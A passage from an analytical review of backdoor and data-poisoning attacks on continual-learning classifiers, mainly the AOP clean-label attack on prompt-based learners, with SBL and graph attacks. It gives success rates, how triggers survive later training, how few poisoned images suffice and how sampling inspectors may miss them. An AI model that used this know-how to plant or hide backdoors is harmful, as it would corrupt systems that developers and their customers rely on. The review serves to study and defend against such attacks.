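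Umer and Polikar's faint frame relied on weights that EWC leaves unprotected, which is nearly the opposite of the latent attacker's approach. Their attacker wanted to change an existing model, not to prevent change as the latent attacker does.

The researchers tested both attacks with six learners, three datasets and two networks, and marked 5 per cent of the first task's training images with a small black square. Across these 36 combinations, the ASR ranged from 82 to 95 per cent for the latent attack and from 85 to 99 per cent for the blind attack. When the trigger was a real object, an orange ball in photographs, the latent attack's ASR was 86 per cent under LwF and 82 per cent under DGR. In a sequence of ten text-classification tasks, where the trigger was the name of a baseball player, the ASR averaged 93 per cent and ended at 85 per cent.

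A control experiment supports the explanation better than the attention maps do. When the researchers tied the backdoor to random neurons, its loss rose sharply from the second task onwards, whereas it stayed low through all five tasks when they used important neurons. They repeated the experiment twenty times with different random starting points.

The attacks had a modest effect on accuracy. For ResNet-18, the latent attack reduced clean accuracy by an average of 3.9 per cent with penalty and gating methods and 5.2 per cent with replay. The corresponding average changes for the smaller network were a 4.6 per cent loss and a 0.6 per cent gain. The paper calls such losses negligible, but some individual losses were larger. On Split MNIST with EWC, the smaller network's accuracy fell from 100 to 91 per cent, and a developer who knew how easy that dataset is would probably look for the cause.

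All these tests were task-incremental. The latent attack's 82 to 95 per cent is a reason to be cautious about pre-trained checkpoints from unknown sources. It is weak evidence about supplier A's stickers, for which the averages of 73 to 75 per cent are the closer comparison.

### Rehearsing the clean-up

An attacker who controls all of the training can also prepare the backdoor for the defender's attempt to remove it. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor training as a continual-learning problem. The attacker trains a complete model and passes it to a user, who fine-tunes it on a small clean dataset. For the attacker, the backdoor is an old task and the fine-tuning is a new one that could erase it.

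Sequential backdoor learning (SBL) has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the model on clean and poisoned samples together, using a procedure that favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In the second, the attacker imitates the user's later fine-tuning by training on clean data only, in small steps, usually with a method such as EWC to preserve the backdoor. The model therefore already does well on clean data when the user begins fine-tuning, so the gradients are small and the weights change less.

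*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides some independent support for viewing the backdoor as a separate task that the model learns earlier. In its experiments, the attack success rate peaked within the first five passes over a poisoned dataset, while the clean task took longer to learn.

The table compares an ordinary BadNets backdoor with one trained using SBL with EWC. Before fine-tuning, both had an ASR above 99 per cent. The figures in the table were measured after the stronger of two ordinary fine-tuning runs.

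| Data | Ordinary training: ASR | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | SBL: ASR | SBL: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 89% | 100% | 92% |
| German traffic signs | 3% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

The weaker run was less reliable even against ordinary backdoors. On the traffic signs, it cut the attack success rate of two attacks to below 3 per cent but left that of BadNets at 93 per cent.

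Further tests on CIFAR-10 measured the ASR after the stronger fine-tuning with different parts of the method removed. Ordinary one-stage training that favoured flat regions left an ASR of only 3 per cent. The two stages without the flatness procedure left 23 per cent, or 41 per cent with EWC in the second stage. The two stages and the flatness procedure together left 100 per cent with or without EWC, so the combination did not need EWC's weight penalty on this dataset.

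When the attacker took larger steps in the second stage, clean training without EWC reduced the ASR to 7 per cent before the user had done anything. With EWC, the ASR stayed at 82 per cent, although clean accuracy was about four points lower. This is the most direct evidence here that protecting important weights can preserve a backdoor through clean training.

SBL has limited relevance to a sequence of suppliers because its attacker controls the whole training process and the user's fine-tuning data come from the same classes as the attacker's. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive training on several tasks with new classes.

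Even an attacker with access to the weights cannot guarantee that a backdoor will survive later training. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes fine-tuning a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but a backdoor that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass over the data.

### Conditions that favour persistence

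Li and colleagues give the most systematic evidence on which conditions affect a backdoor's survival when the attacker can only poison data. They varied one condition at a time and counted how many clean updates, up to 14, the backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50 per cent.

Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those from a later update. Li and colleagues think that full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. An early supplier may therefore have an advantage, even though its backdoor has to survive more training afterwards. Zhong and colleagues' results for DGR are consistent with this, since the backdoor spread forwards better than backwards.

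Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified mathematical setting, where the loss has a single lowest point, enough clean training always removes the backdoor, and more poison makes this take longer. The guarantee does not apply to deep networks, because their loss has many low points, some of which combine good clean accuracy with a working backdoor. In the experiments, unlike in the simplified setting, raising the poisoning rate improved the backdoor's survival only up to a point, beyond which survival declined and eventually reached zero. The researchers do not establish why.

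Larger trigger patches and stronger patterns survived more updates than faint ones, but they are also easier for an inspector to see. A real object such as supplier A's sticker may partly avoid this problem because it looks natural in a photograph.

The model forgot the backdoor sooner when the images changed more between updates. Li and colleagues changed only the angle, colour or brightness of images from the same ten classes. Entirely new classes are presumably a bigger change, which would help explain why backdoors faded on Split CIFAR-10.

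Raising the learning rate a hundredfold removed all three tested backdoors within one update, but after fifteen updates accuracy had dropped from 99 to 91 per cent on MNIST and from 92 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raises the rate to a high peak and then lowers it removed most backdoors just as quickly and kept accuracy at 99 and 91 per cent respectively. However, every update included all ten classes. In class-incremental learning, where old classes are absent, such large steps might erase those classes too, and Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive updates can disturb legitimate knowledge. More varied data may matter more than longer training. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), a study of language models, adding fine-tuning samples made some triggers stop working, while repeating the same samples for 25 passes had little effect.

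Cui and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing forgetting tend to prolong backdoors in language models, provided the model stays good at the task the attacker targeted. A developer therefore can't choose a learner by its accuracy on clean data alone, because the learner that forgets least may also keep the backdoor longest.

A supplier chooses the trigger and the number of poisoned images, and may be able to choose when to deliver them. The developer chooses the learner and the size of the updates, and the other suppliers determine how different the later data are. An attacker with only its own photographs therefore needs a trigger that works under training conditions it cannot see or control.

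## How can one supplier's data affect everyone else's classes?

Nguyen and colleagues designed an attack for a supplier in this position, called AOP ("Attack On Prompt"). It targets class-incremental learners that use a prompt pool. The attacker controls only the images of one class, such as apples, and cannot change their labels.

The attacker wants the model to classify every image with the trigger as an apple, after any task in the sequence. This includes images of classes the model learned before the apples and of classes that other suppliers deliver later.

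The trigger is a faint pattern δ that covers the whole image. Adding it to an image x gives the triggered image x + δ, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. The attacker uses the same pattern on every image but makes it stronger at test time than in the training data. A customer at the self-service till could not apply it with a sticker, because it has to be added to the picture between the camera and the classifier. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's inputs as well as a contract to supply apple images.

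Because the labels are correct, the model can learn the class without using the trigger pattern. AOP therefore builds on *Narcissus* (2022), the clean-label attack whose effect faded in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Narcissus needs examples of only the target class. It optimises its trigger in advance on a substitute model so that a network easily connects the trigger with the target class and a few poisoned images are enough.

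### How L2P chooses prompts

L2P picks the few prompts whose keys are closest to an image's features. If q(x) is the feature vector that the frozen network computes for image x, and k is a prompt's key, L2P measures closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q(x) · k) / (|q(x)| |k|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Training reduces classification errors and also pulls the chosen keys towards the features of the images that selected them. *CODA-Prompt* (2022), which presents a later method of the same name, compares this to clustering, because the keys move towards groups of similar images and the classification loss does not update them directly. An image can select the wrong prompt even without an attacker. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives the example of an image of a Persian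 cat that selects the prompt for tabby cats because the two look alike.

Training changes the keys but not the network that computes q(x). An attacker with a copy of that network can therefore calculate how a trigger will move an image's features, and this effect stays the same after every later task.

### Why steering the choice could reach unseen classes

Suppose there are only two features, and the pool has two prompts with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that the trigger lowers the first feature by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.7.

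| Image | Features | Similarity to key 1 | Similarity to key 2 | Chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Carrot with trigger | (0.3, 1.0) | 0.29 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Leek | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Leek with trigger | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.98 | 2 |

The same shift redirects both vegetables, although the attacker has never seen a photograph of either. So far, the shift only makes them select the wrong prompt, and training on the poisoned apples has to connect that prompt with the answer "apple". When the victim trains on these apples, their features also select prompt 2. Training pulls the prompt's key closer to the triggered features and adjusts the prompt and the classifier to produce the answer "apple". A carrot with the trigger may later select the same prompt and be classified as an apple.

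Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a change of label mapping. The frozen network learned its features for one set of categories, and the prompts help translate them into the labels of a new dataset. On this view, the trigger activates a wrong translation and does not have to make a carrot look like an apple, so the image's content matters less. But in a real network, the same pixel pattern moves the features of different images by different amounts, so the attack needs a shift large and consistent enough to work on most of them.

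The researchers' evidence for steering comes from two methods. DualPrompt, a successor to L2P, adds prompts shared by all tasks, and its variant DualPrompt-PGP restricts the direction of prompt updates. DualPrompt's selections for triggered images were concentrated on particular prompts, while its selections for clean images were spread more evenly. In DualPrompt-PGP, the prompt key most similar to triggered images was the least similar to clean images.

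These plots show that the trigger changes which prompts the learner selects, but not that this change causes the wrong answers. The attacker's loss rewards a pattern only for producing the target class and doesn't refer to prompts or keys, so the new choice of prompts could be a side effect. Nguyen and colleagues don't show the corresponding plots for L2P, the learner on which they modelled the attack.

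Research on clean learners gives further reason for doubt. In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the prompts selected for different test images were, with 100 meaning that every image gets the same prompt. L2P scored 97 on CIFAR-100 and 93 on ImageNet-R. When they removed the selection step, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 68.4 to 69.4 per cent on ImageNet-R. If the prompts are nearly interchangeable, selecting a different one for an image should make little difference.

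Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, found no meaningful relation between an image's class and the prompts L2P chose for it. They also tested selection in a setting where the learner sees each image once and is not told when the task changes. Final accuracy was 82.1 per cent with prompts chosen by similarity, 81.9 per cent with prompts chosen at random and 82.4 per cent with a single prompt.

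Prompt selection seems to matter more when the tasks are very different. Wang and colleagues trained L2P on a sequence of five image collections, including digits, clothing and small photographs. Replacing the pool of prompts with a single prompt reduced average accuracy from 81 to 52 per cent. But in AOP's experiments, the tasks came from a single collection, either ImageNet-R or the bird photographs of CUB200. On both collections, Thede and colleagues found that a simple learner without prompt selection was more accurate than L2P.

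A trigger might still exploit a selection step that contributes little to clean accuracy, because the trigger can move features in ways that ordinary images do not. There is some support for this in the finding that AOP was weakest against CODA-Prompt, although the difference was large only in the longest task sequence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to CODA-Prompt's use of a weighted sum of all its prompts, which lets clean prompts continue to influence a triggered image.

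A simpler explanation is that the attack reaches other suppliers' classes through shared parts of the model. All classes use the same final classifier, and often much the same prompts. Training on poisoned apples could make these parts respond to the trigger whichever prompts the learner selects. Testing AOP on a learner with one fixed prompt would help to separate the two explanations, because the attack could not influence which prompt is used. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test.

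### Replacing the data the attacker cannot see

The attacker has to finish the trigger before delivering its photographs, and it cannot do this with its apple photographs alone. A model trained only on apples would label every image as an apple, so the attacker could not use it to find patterns that favour apples over other classes.

In AOP, the attacker uses a public image collection, the surrogate dataset, in place of the other suppliers' data. It trains its own continual learner, the surrogate learner, on this dataset and its apple photographs. It then searches for a pattern that makes this learner assign those photographs to "apple" as strongly as possible. The surrogate dataset's other classes give the learner something to distinguish apples from, and they need not include carrots or cherries.

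Nguyen and colleagues attribute the transfer to label mapping, but the frozen network may be at least as important. In most of their experiments, the surrogate and the victim used networks with the same design and pre-training data, so a pattern that moves features in a certain direction on the attacker's computer should do something similar on the victim's, even for different photographs. The attack worked with either of two public datasets as the surrogate, so it does not seem to depend on one lucky choice.

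### Preparing for later updates

A trigger that works on the surrogate learner may stop working after the victim learns its next task. L2P's main weights stay frozen, but its classifier changes. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) points out that L2P's entire prompt pool remains trainable, so some forgetting in the pool is inevitable.

AOP therefore optimises the trigger against a learner that keeps changing. The attacker first trains the surrogate learner on part of the public data and finds a trigger for it, then alternates between training the learner on the rest of the data and adjusting the trigger to the updated learner. A trigger that depends on one state of the prompts is likely to lose its effect during this process, while one that works across many states is more likely to survive updates the attacker cannot see.

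The idea resembles Pham and colleagues' rehearsed clean-up, except that a data supplier can change only its images, not the model's weights.

The attacker's simulation is also incomplete because the training objective Nguyen and colleagues give for the surrogate learner uses only clean images, so it never learns the backdoor. The attacker can test whether a pattern keeps its effect as clean prompts change, but not whether a model that has learned the backdoor would forget it.

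Nguyen and colleagues found that AOP persisted over later tasks while Narcissus's success rate fell sharply, and they attribute the difference to AOP's changing surrogate learner. Their comparison doesn't show how much the changing surrogate contributed, because AOP also uses a different loss function. In another experiment, more rounds of alternation did not consistently improve the attack.

### A backdoor or an adversarial pattern?

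An attacker who optimises a pattern on a clean surrogate learner may end up with an adversarial perturbation, which also fools a clean victim. Such a perturbation would work even if the developer had rejected all the poisoned photographs, but Nguyen and colleagues want to avoid it because defences against adversarial perturbations already exist.

They attribute the problem to the usual loss function, softmax cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class j a score sⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For the target class c, the share and the loss are

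p꜀ = exp(s꜀) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

loss = −log p꜀

Only the differences between scores matter, since raising every score by 10 leaves the shares unchanged. As the target's score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p꜀. This rate approaches zero only when the target's share is far larger than all the other shares combined. Optimising a trigger with this loss therefore favours patterns that raise the target's score far above the others, as adversarial perturbations also do.

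AOP's alternative is binary cross-entropy with a sigmoid function, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid converts a score s into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The push on the target is now 1 − σ(s꜀), which depends only on the target's own score. The table compares the two losses when the target's score is 3 and it has one rival.

| Rival's score | Push on the target with softmax | Push on the target with sigmoid |
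|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| −5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Softmax loss pushes the target's score up strongly when a rival class scores high, whereas with the sigmoid a target score of 3 is nearly good enough whatever the rival's score. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) describes the same difference in ordinary classifier training, where cross-entropy compares scores with one another and binary cross-entropy compares each score with a fixed level. In AOP, the attacker uses the sigmoid loss only to design the trigger, and the victim trains as usual.

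By this argument, the target's score need not keep rising, but the pattern could still be adversarial. The full sigmoid loss has a term for every class, and each rival's term pushes that rival's score down, with a push of 0.99 for the rival whose score is 5. A pattern that raised the target's score above zero and lowered all the others below zero would achieve a low loss and still fool a clean model. Nguyen and colleagues also concede that some competition between classes is still necessary and that relying on the sigmoid loss alone might weaken the attack.

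Direct tests on clean models give better evidence. In four tests with L2P and DualPrompt on ImageNet-R, triggers designed with softmax cross-entropy made clean models classify 34 to 97 per cent of images as the target class. With the sigmoid loss, the rate was zero in all four tests.

With the sigmoid loss, the target class also rarely ranked near the top. It was among a clean learner's five highest-scoring classes for at most 2.7 per cent of triggered images, compared with 2.5 per cent if five of the 200 classes were picked at random. With softmax, it was among the top five for at least 93 per cent of triggered images.

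The final AOP trigger therefore meets the definition of a backdoor in these tests, because it works only after the victim has trained on the poisoned images. This makes it less clear why the victim learns the pattern from so few images. If clean models hardly connect the pattern with the target class, a strong existing association can't be the reason. A weaker one could be, since the trigger could raise the target's score considerably without moving it into the top five.

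### How much the attacker has to guess

The attacker still has to guess what kind of learner the victim uses, although Nguyen and colleagues call their attack black-box. The surrogate learner has the same prompt design and training objective as L2P, and the researchers say this similarity is why AOP works best against L2P.

The experiments on the other victims test how much a wrong guess matters, but only within one family of methods, since all six victims train prompts for a frozen vision transformer of the same size. Five share their pre-training data with the surrogate, while the sixth, HiDe-Prompt, uses a differently pre-trained network. AOP was somewhat less successful against HiDe-Prompt, which Nguyen and colleagues think may be due to the pre-training. But HiDe-Prompt also organises its prompts differently from L2P, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible. The attack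 still usually succeeded, so the surrogate doesn't have to match the victim exactly.

An apple supplier may realistically be able to guess which pre-trained model the supermarket uses. Developers often build on a small number of public models, and a company might mention its choice in a job advertisement or a technical talk. But a supplier who knows nothing about the supermarket's system would also have to guess that it uses prompts, and the experiments did not test the attack on a system that doesn't use them.

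## How well does the single-supplier attack work?

In most published tests of AOP, the victim assigned almost every triggered image to the attacker's class. Nguyen and colleagues attacked six prompt-based learners on ImageNet-R, a set of pictures of 200 kinds of object in many styles, which they divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They also attacked four of the learners on CUB200's 200 bird species, divided into five tasks. In the main tests, the attacker supplied one randomly chosen class in the first task and put the trigger on 25 of its training images.

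The table shows the results on ImageNet-R after the last task. Each figure is an average of three runs, so it covers at most three different target classes.

| Learner | ASR, 5 tasks | ASR, 10 tasks | ASR, 20 tasks | Clean accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 60.5% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 60.7% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 66.0% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 66.3% |
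| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 70.9% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

On CUB200, the ASR was at least 99.9 per cent for L2P, DualPrompt and their two PGP variants. It stayed that high when the attacker's surrogate dataset was CIFAR-100, which contains no birds. This is better evidence that the attack transfers to unfamiliar data than the ImageNet-R results are, because the surrogate for those was TinyImageNet, whose categories also come from ImageNet.

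On ImageNet-R, the trigger seems to work because of the poisoning, since AOP's final triggers did not fool clean L2P and DualPrompt models. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this check for CUB200, CODA-Prompt or HiDe-Prompt, so it is less certain that the backdoor accounts for the whole ASR in those cases.

### What clean accuracy can hide

The attack hardly changed average clean accuracy. The largest loss on ImageNet-R was 1.0 percentage point, for CODA-Prompt with five tasks, and in two tests accuracy rose slightly. By comparison, the latent attack by Guo and colleagues lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about four to five points. Some of AOP's changes are too small to interpret. The paper gives the clean accuracy of L2P-PGP with ten tasks as 61.7 per cent in one table and 62.7 in another, apparently for the same experiment. That difference is larger than nearly all the reported losses.

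An average over 200 classes also barely reflects accuracy on the attacker's own class. If the model stopped recognising ordinary images of that class altogether, average accuracy would fall by only about half a point. This could happen on CUB200, where the supplier delivers about 30 training images and poisons 25 of them, leaving about five clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy for the target class alone. A developer who tests each class separately might notice damage that the average does not show.

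### Why the attack weakened over twenty tasks

Every learner had its lowest ASR on the 20-task sequence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the model goes through more updates after learning the backdoor.

Dividing the same collection into more tasks also makes the first task smaller, which should have helped the attacker because the 25 poisoned images then make up a larger share of it. Their share rises from 0.5 per cent with five tasks (about 4,800 training images in the first task) to 2 per cent with 20 tasks (about 1,200). The ASR still fell, which supports the forgetting explanation.

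The decline was much larger for CODA-Prompt than for the others, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to its weighted sum of all prompts:

combined prompt = Σ αᵢ(x) pᵢ

where pᵢ is a prompt and αᵢ(x) its weight for image x. Suppose for simplicity that the weights add up to 1, and that a trigger moves 70 per cent of the weight to prompts that favour "apple". The other 30 per cent still comes from prompts that may favour the correct answer. In L2P, a trigger that changes the whole selection removes the influence of the other prompts completely.

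This explanation is incomplete, because CODA-Prompt also used a weighted sum in the five-task sequence, where its ASR was 98 per cent. With ten tasks, HiDe-Prompt had a lower ASR than CODA-Prompt. The number of tasks must also matter. Perhaps prompts trained on later, clean tasks gain more influence on the sum as the sequence grows, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

CODA-Prompt's result also suggests that a learner that retains its tasks better does not necessarily retain a backdoor better. Its clean accuracy after 20 tasks was about ten points higher than L2P's, while its ASR was 27 points lower. However, an ASR of 71 per cent is still dangerous, and it might have been higher if the attacker had prepared the trigger on an imitation of CODA-Prompt instead of L2P.

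The 71 per cent is also an average over all 20 tasks, so the attack might rarely succeed on some of the other suppliers' tasks. Nguyen and colleagues plot the ASR for each task with CODA-Prompt, but only for the ten-task sequence.

### Early and late suppliers

The attacker's position in the sequence made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues placed the target class in the first, fourth or last of ten ImageNet-R tasks and attacked L2P and L2P-PGP.

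| Task with the poisoned class | ASR, L2P | ASR, L2P-PGP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

AOP succeeded whether the attacker supplied the first task or the tenth. A backdoor planted in the first task has to survive nine clean tasks and spread to classes the model has not yet seen. One planted in the tenth has to spread backwards to 180 classes the model already knows, with no clean training afterwards. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, a backdoor that arrived last had a much weaker effect on earlier tasks. Their learners, datasets and trigger were all different, so it is unclear which of these protected the earlier tasks.

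Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slight advantage of late suppliers to the shorter time for forgetting. That is plausible, but the advantage is at most half a percentage point. The test would be more informative for CODA-Prompt with 20 tasks, where forgetting could weaken the attack much more, so a late supplier might have a considerable advantage.

### Comparison with older attacks

Narcissus was much less successful in the same setting. The table gives its ASR on CUB200 after five tasks, calculated as AOP's ASR minus the improvement over Narcissus that Nguyen and colleagues report.

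| Learner | AOP, either surrogate | Narcissus, TinyImageNet | Narcissus, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 100% | 14% | 35% |
| L2P-PGP | 100% | 10% | 31% |
| DualPrompt | 100% | 43% | 58% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 100% | 43% | 55% |

The figures for L2P and L2P-PGP are low because Narcissus's ASR, which was high after the first task, fell sharply as the model learned new classes. This agrees with the fading that Guo and colleagues observed. It is also easier to interpret than their result, because with 200 classes a model that ignores the trigger would rarely choose the target class by accident.

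Label Consistent, an older clean-label attack, was already much less effective than the other two attacks after the first task. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it was designed for an attacker who controls more of the training data. A supplier who copied a published attack without adapting it to one class and a long training sequence might therefore achieve little.

The comparison with Narcissus somewhat favors AOP. Nguyen and colleagues gave Narcissus the same amount of training as the first two stages of AOP, but AOP then continued for two more. On CUB200, the first two stages took about two hours and all four took about nine, so some of the difference in results may come from the extra computation. A fairer test would also give Narcissus nine hours, although more time on an unchanging surrogate model would not necessarily prepare its trigger for later updates.

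The attack is also cheap enough that computing costs would hardly deter a dishonest supplier. Nguyen and colleagues report that preparation took only about twelve hours, even on ImageNet-R, using NVIDIA V100 graphics processors, a type that was several years old when they published.

### What 25 images amount to

When N suppliers deliver equally many images and only one is dishonest, the poisoned share of that supplier's delivery is N times the overall poisoning rate. The 25 images are therefore a far larger share of the attacker's class than of the whole training set. *DualPrompt* (2022), which introduced the division of ImageNet-R into tasks, gives 24,000 training images, or 120 per class on average. According to *Adaptive Adapter Routing for Long-Tailed Class-Incremental Learning* (2024), the largest class has 349 training images and the smallest about 11 per cent as many, or roughly 38.

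*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) reports 11,788 bird images, with 60 for most species. These counts include the test images. *Exploiting Web Images for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition by Eliminating Noisy Samples* (2021) gives 5,994 images for training, about 30 per species.

| Class | Training images in the class | 25 images as a share of the whole training set | 25 images as a share of the supplier's class |
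|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, largest | 349 | 0.10% | 7% |
| ImageNet-R, average | 120 | 0.10% | 21% |
| ImageNet-R, smallest | about 38 | 0.10% | about 65% |
| CUB200, typical | 30 | 0.42% | 83% |

The overall poisoning rate for CUB200 is slightly below the 0.5 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues give. The attack success rate on that dataset was near-perfect when the supplier tampered with about five out of every six of its photographs.

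Nguyen and colleagues took the limit of 25 images from Narcissus, which emphasises that its attack alters 0.05 per cent of the training data or less. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, 25 images are 0.05 per cent of the training data but only 0.5 per cent of the target class. They would be a much larger share of a small class of birds.

### Five poisoned images can be enough

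The attacker does not always need such a large share. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images in another test on ten ImageNet-R tasks.

| Poisoned images | Share of the whole training set | Share of an average class | ASR, L2P | ASR, L2P-PGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 4% | 92% | 91% |
| 25 | 0.10% | 21% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

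In the supplement to the longer version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues claim a success rate of over 90 per cent at a poisoning rate as low as 0.01 per cent. Their table in the same supplement shows only 10 to 14 per cent success at that rate, and the attack first exceeds 90 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.02 per cent. The image counts and percentages in the table agree with each other, so the error is probably in the text. The conference version, published in 2025, contains neither the claim nor the table.

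The corrected figure is still alarming, because five images are only about 4 per cent of an average class. But Nguyen and colleagues report it only for L2P and L2P-PGP, the learners most similar to the attacker's surrogate. They do not report results with five images for CODA-Prompt, or for CUB200, where five images would be a sixth of the class.

Because the ASR rises steeply between two and five images, a developer who removes most of the poisoned images may not stop the attack. If the supplier delivered 25 poisoned images and the developer removed 20, the remaining five might still give an ASR of about 92 per cent. Rejecting the whole delivery would be safer than deleting only the images that look suspicious.

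### What an inspector could find

Suppose an inspector looks at a random 20 of the 120 images a supplier delivers. If 25 of the 120 carry the trigger, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 99 per cent. If five carry it, the chance is about 60 per cent, and if two do, about 31 per cent. An attacker who poisons five images instead of 25 loses less than eight points of ASR against L2P and is considerably harder to catch. On CUB200, where the supplier has 30 images, poisoning 25 leaves only five clean, so any sample of six must include at least one poisoned image.

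Inspecting 20 images from each of 200 suppliers means inspecting 4,000 images, a sixth of ImageNet-R's training set. A random sixth of the whole set would include a poisoned image about as often, so these calculations don't show that sampling by supplier is more efficient.

Inspecting by supplier lets a developer compare images from one source with each other. AOP's trigger is the same pattern on every poisoned image. It appears on one image in five in the attacker's own delivery, but on only about one in a thousand in the whole ImageNet-R training set, where a search for repeated patterns could easily miss it. A developer can also make this comparison when each delivery arrives, before having to delete the images.

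An inspector may still fail to recognise a poisoned image, because its label is correct and the training trigger changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6 per cent of the range. The chances above are the chances that the sample contains a poisoned image. The chance of noticing it is lower if the inspector relies on eyesight alone.

### A stronger trigger at test time

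At test time, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the trigger by three, which allows changes of up to 48 steps, or about 19 per cent of the range. Earlier clean-label attacks, including Narcissus, also amplify their triggers. The published ASRs were therefore measured with a stronger trigger than the faint pattern in the training images. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the ASR at the original strength.

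The stronger pattern could go unnoticed at a self-service till, where a program may classify the picture without anyone looking at it. A doctor who checks each scan next to the model's answer might see it. Many systems crop or compress pictures before classifying them, which could damage a precise pattern of pixel changes. The published results do not show how well the trigger would work after these changes.

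### Conditions the experiments leave out

All six victims train prompts for vision transformers, so the results give little evidence of how well the attack would work on learners that retrain the whole network, or on prompt-based systems for sound or text.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated the suppliers, dividing two research collections by class and treating each class as a separate supplier's delivery. Real suppliers may use different cameras, lighting and backgrounds, and several may deliver images of the same class. If three honest suppliers also sent apples, the model would see many more apples without the trigger, and the poisoned images would be a smaller share of the class. This might weaken the backdoor, although the attack's success with five images suggests that modest dilution would not be enough against L2P.

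Nguyen and colleagues simulated the developer rather than attacking a deployed system. In their main tests, the developer accepted every image and trained on the attacker's delivery without checking it. The success rates therefore do not include the chance that a developer would reject the poisoned delivery.

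## Which other systems are exposed?

Nguyen and colleagues tested AOP only on image classifiers, but many other systems also learn in stages from material that outsiders provide. How exposed a system is depends largely on whether that material is records, sensor readings, changes to the model's weights or text on a public web page.

### Networks of linked items

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them, such as research papers that cite each other. A graph neural network classifies a node by its own features and those of its neighbours. It does this through rounds of message passing. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' information with its own, so information travels one link further. Some developers train these networks continually because new nodes and classes keep arriving.

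The trigger can be a small group of fake nodes that the attacker links to a real one. In a citation network, the attacker might link a few fake papers to the paper they want the model to misclassify.

*BadGCL* compares a new attack of this kind with eight older graph attacks and two attacks from other areas of continual learning. The researchers simulated the setting by dividing each of four research datasets into 20 to 35 tasks, poisoning only the first task and measuring the result after the last. The table shows the outcome for CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes in 35 tasks. The learner replays compressed summaries of old nodes and their surroundings.

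| Attack | Task-incremental: ASR | Task-incremental: clean accuracy | Class-incremental: ASR | Class-incremental: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93% | – | 78% |
| Eight older graph attacks | 50–55% | 72–86% | 3% | 14–19% |
| Latent attack by Guo and colleagues, adapted | 83% | 82% | 3% | 39% |
| Attack by Cui and colleagues, adapted | 89% | 85% | 68% | 59% |
| *BadGCL* | 99% | 93% | 99% | 78% |

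The older attacks clearly decayed, since their ASR was at or near 100 per cent after the first task. They may have stopped working in the task-incremental test, because with two classes per task, a model unaffected by the trigger can still have an ASR of about 50 per cent.

The class-incremental figures are harder to interpret because clean accuracy collapsed too, and a model that has lost most of what it learned has probably lost the backdoor as well. These results therefore don't show that clean training removes a backdoor from a model that still works well. The extent of the damage from poisoning one task in 35 is also surprising, since AOP lowered accuracy by at most one point. The paper attributes part of the older attacks' failure to harm done during the poisoning.

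**Agreement between updates.** The new attack relies on the same idea as the one by Cui and colleagues, which is to choose a trigger whose training updates agree with those of clean data. If L_c is the loss on the first task's clean data and L_b the backdoor loss, then

L_b = L_c + gap

The learner's protection against forgetting keeps L_c low. If the gap between L_c and L_b also stays small, L_b stays low, and the protection meant for legitimate knowledge helps preserve the backdoor.

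To find such a trigger, the attacker trains a clean model on the first task and computes its gradient g_c. The attacker then compares the backdoor's gradient g_b with g_c and with gradients gᵣ from random subsets of the clean data. If s is cosine similarity, the quantity to minimise is

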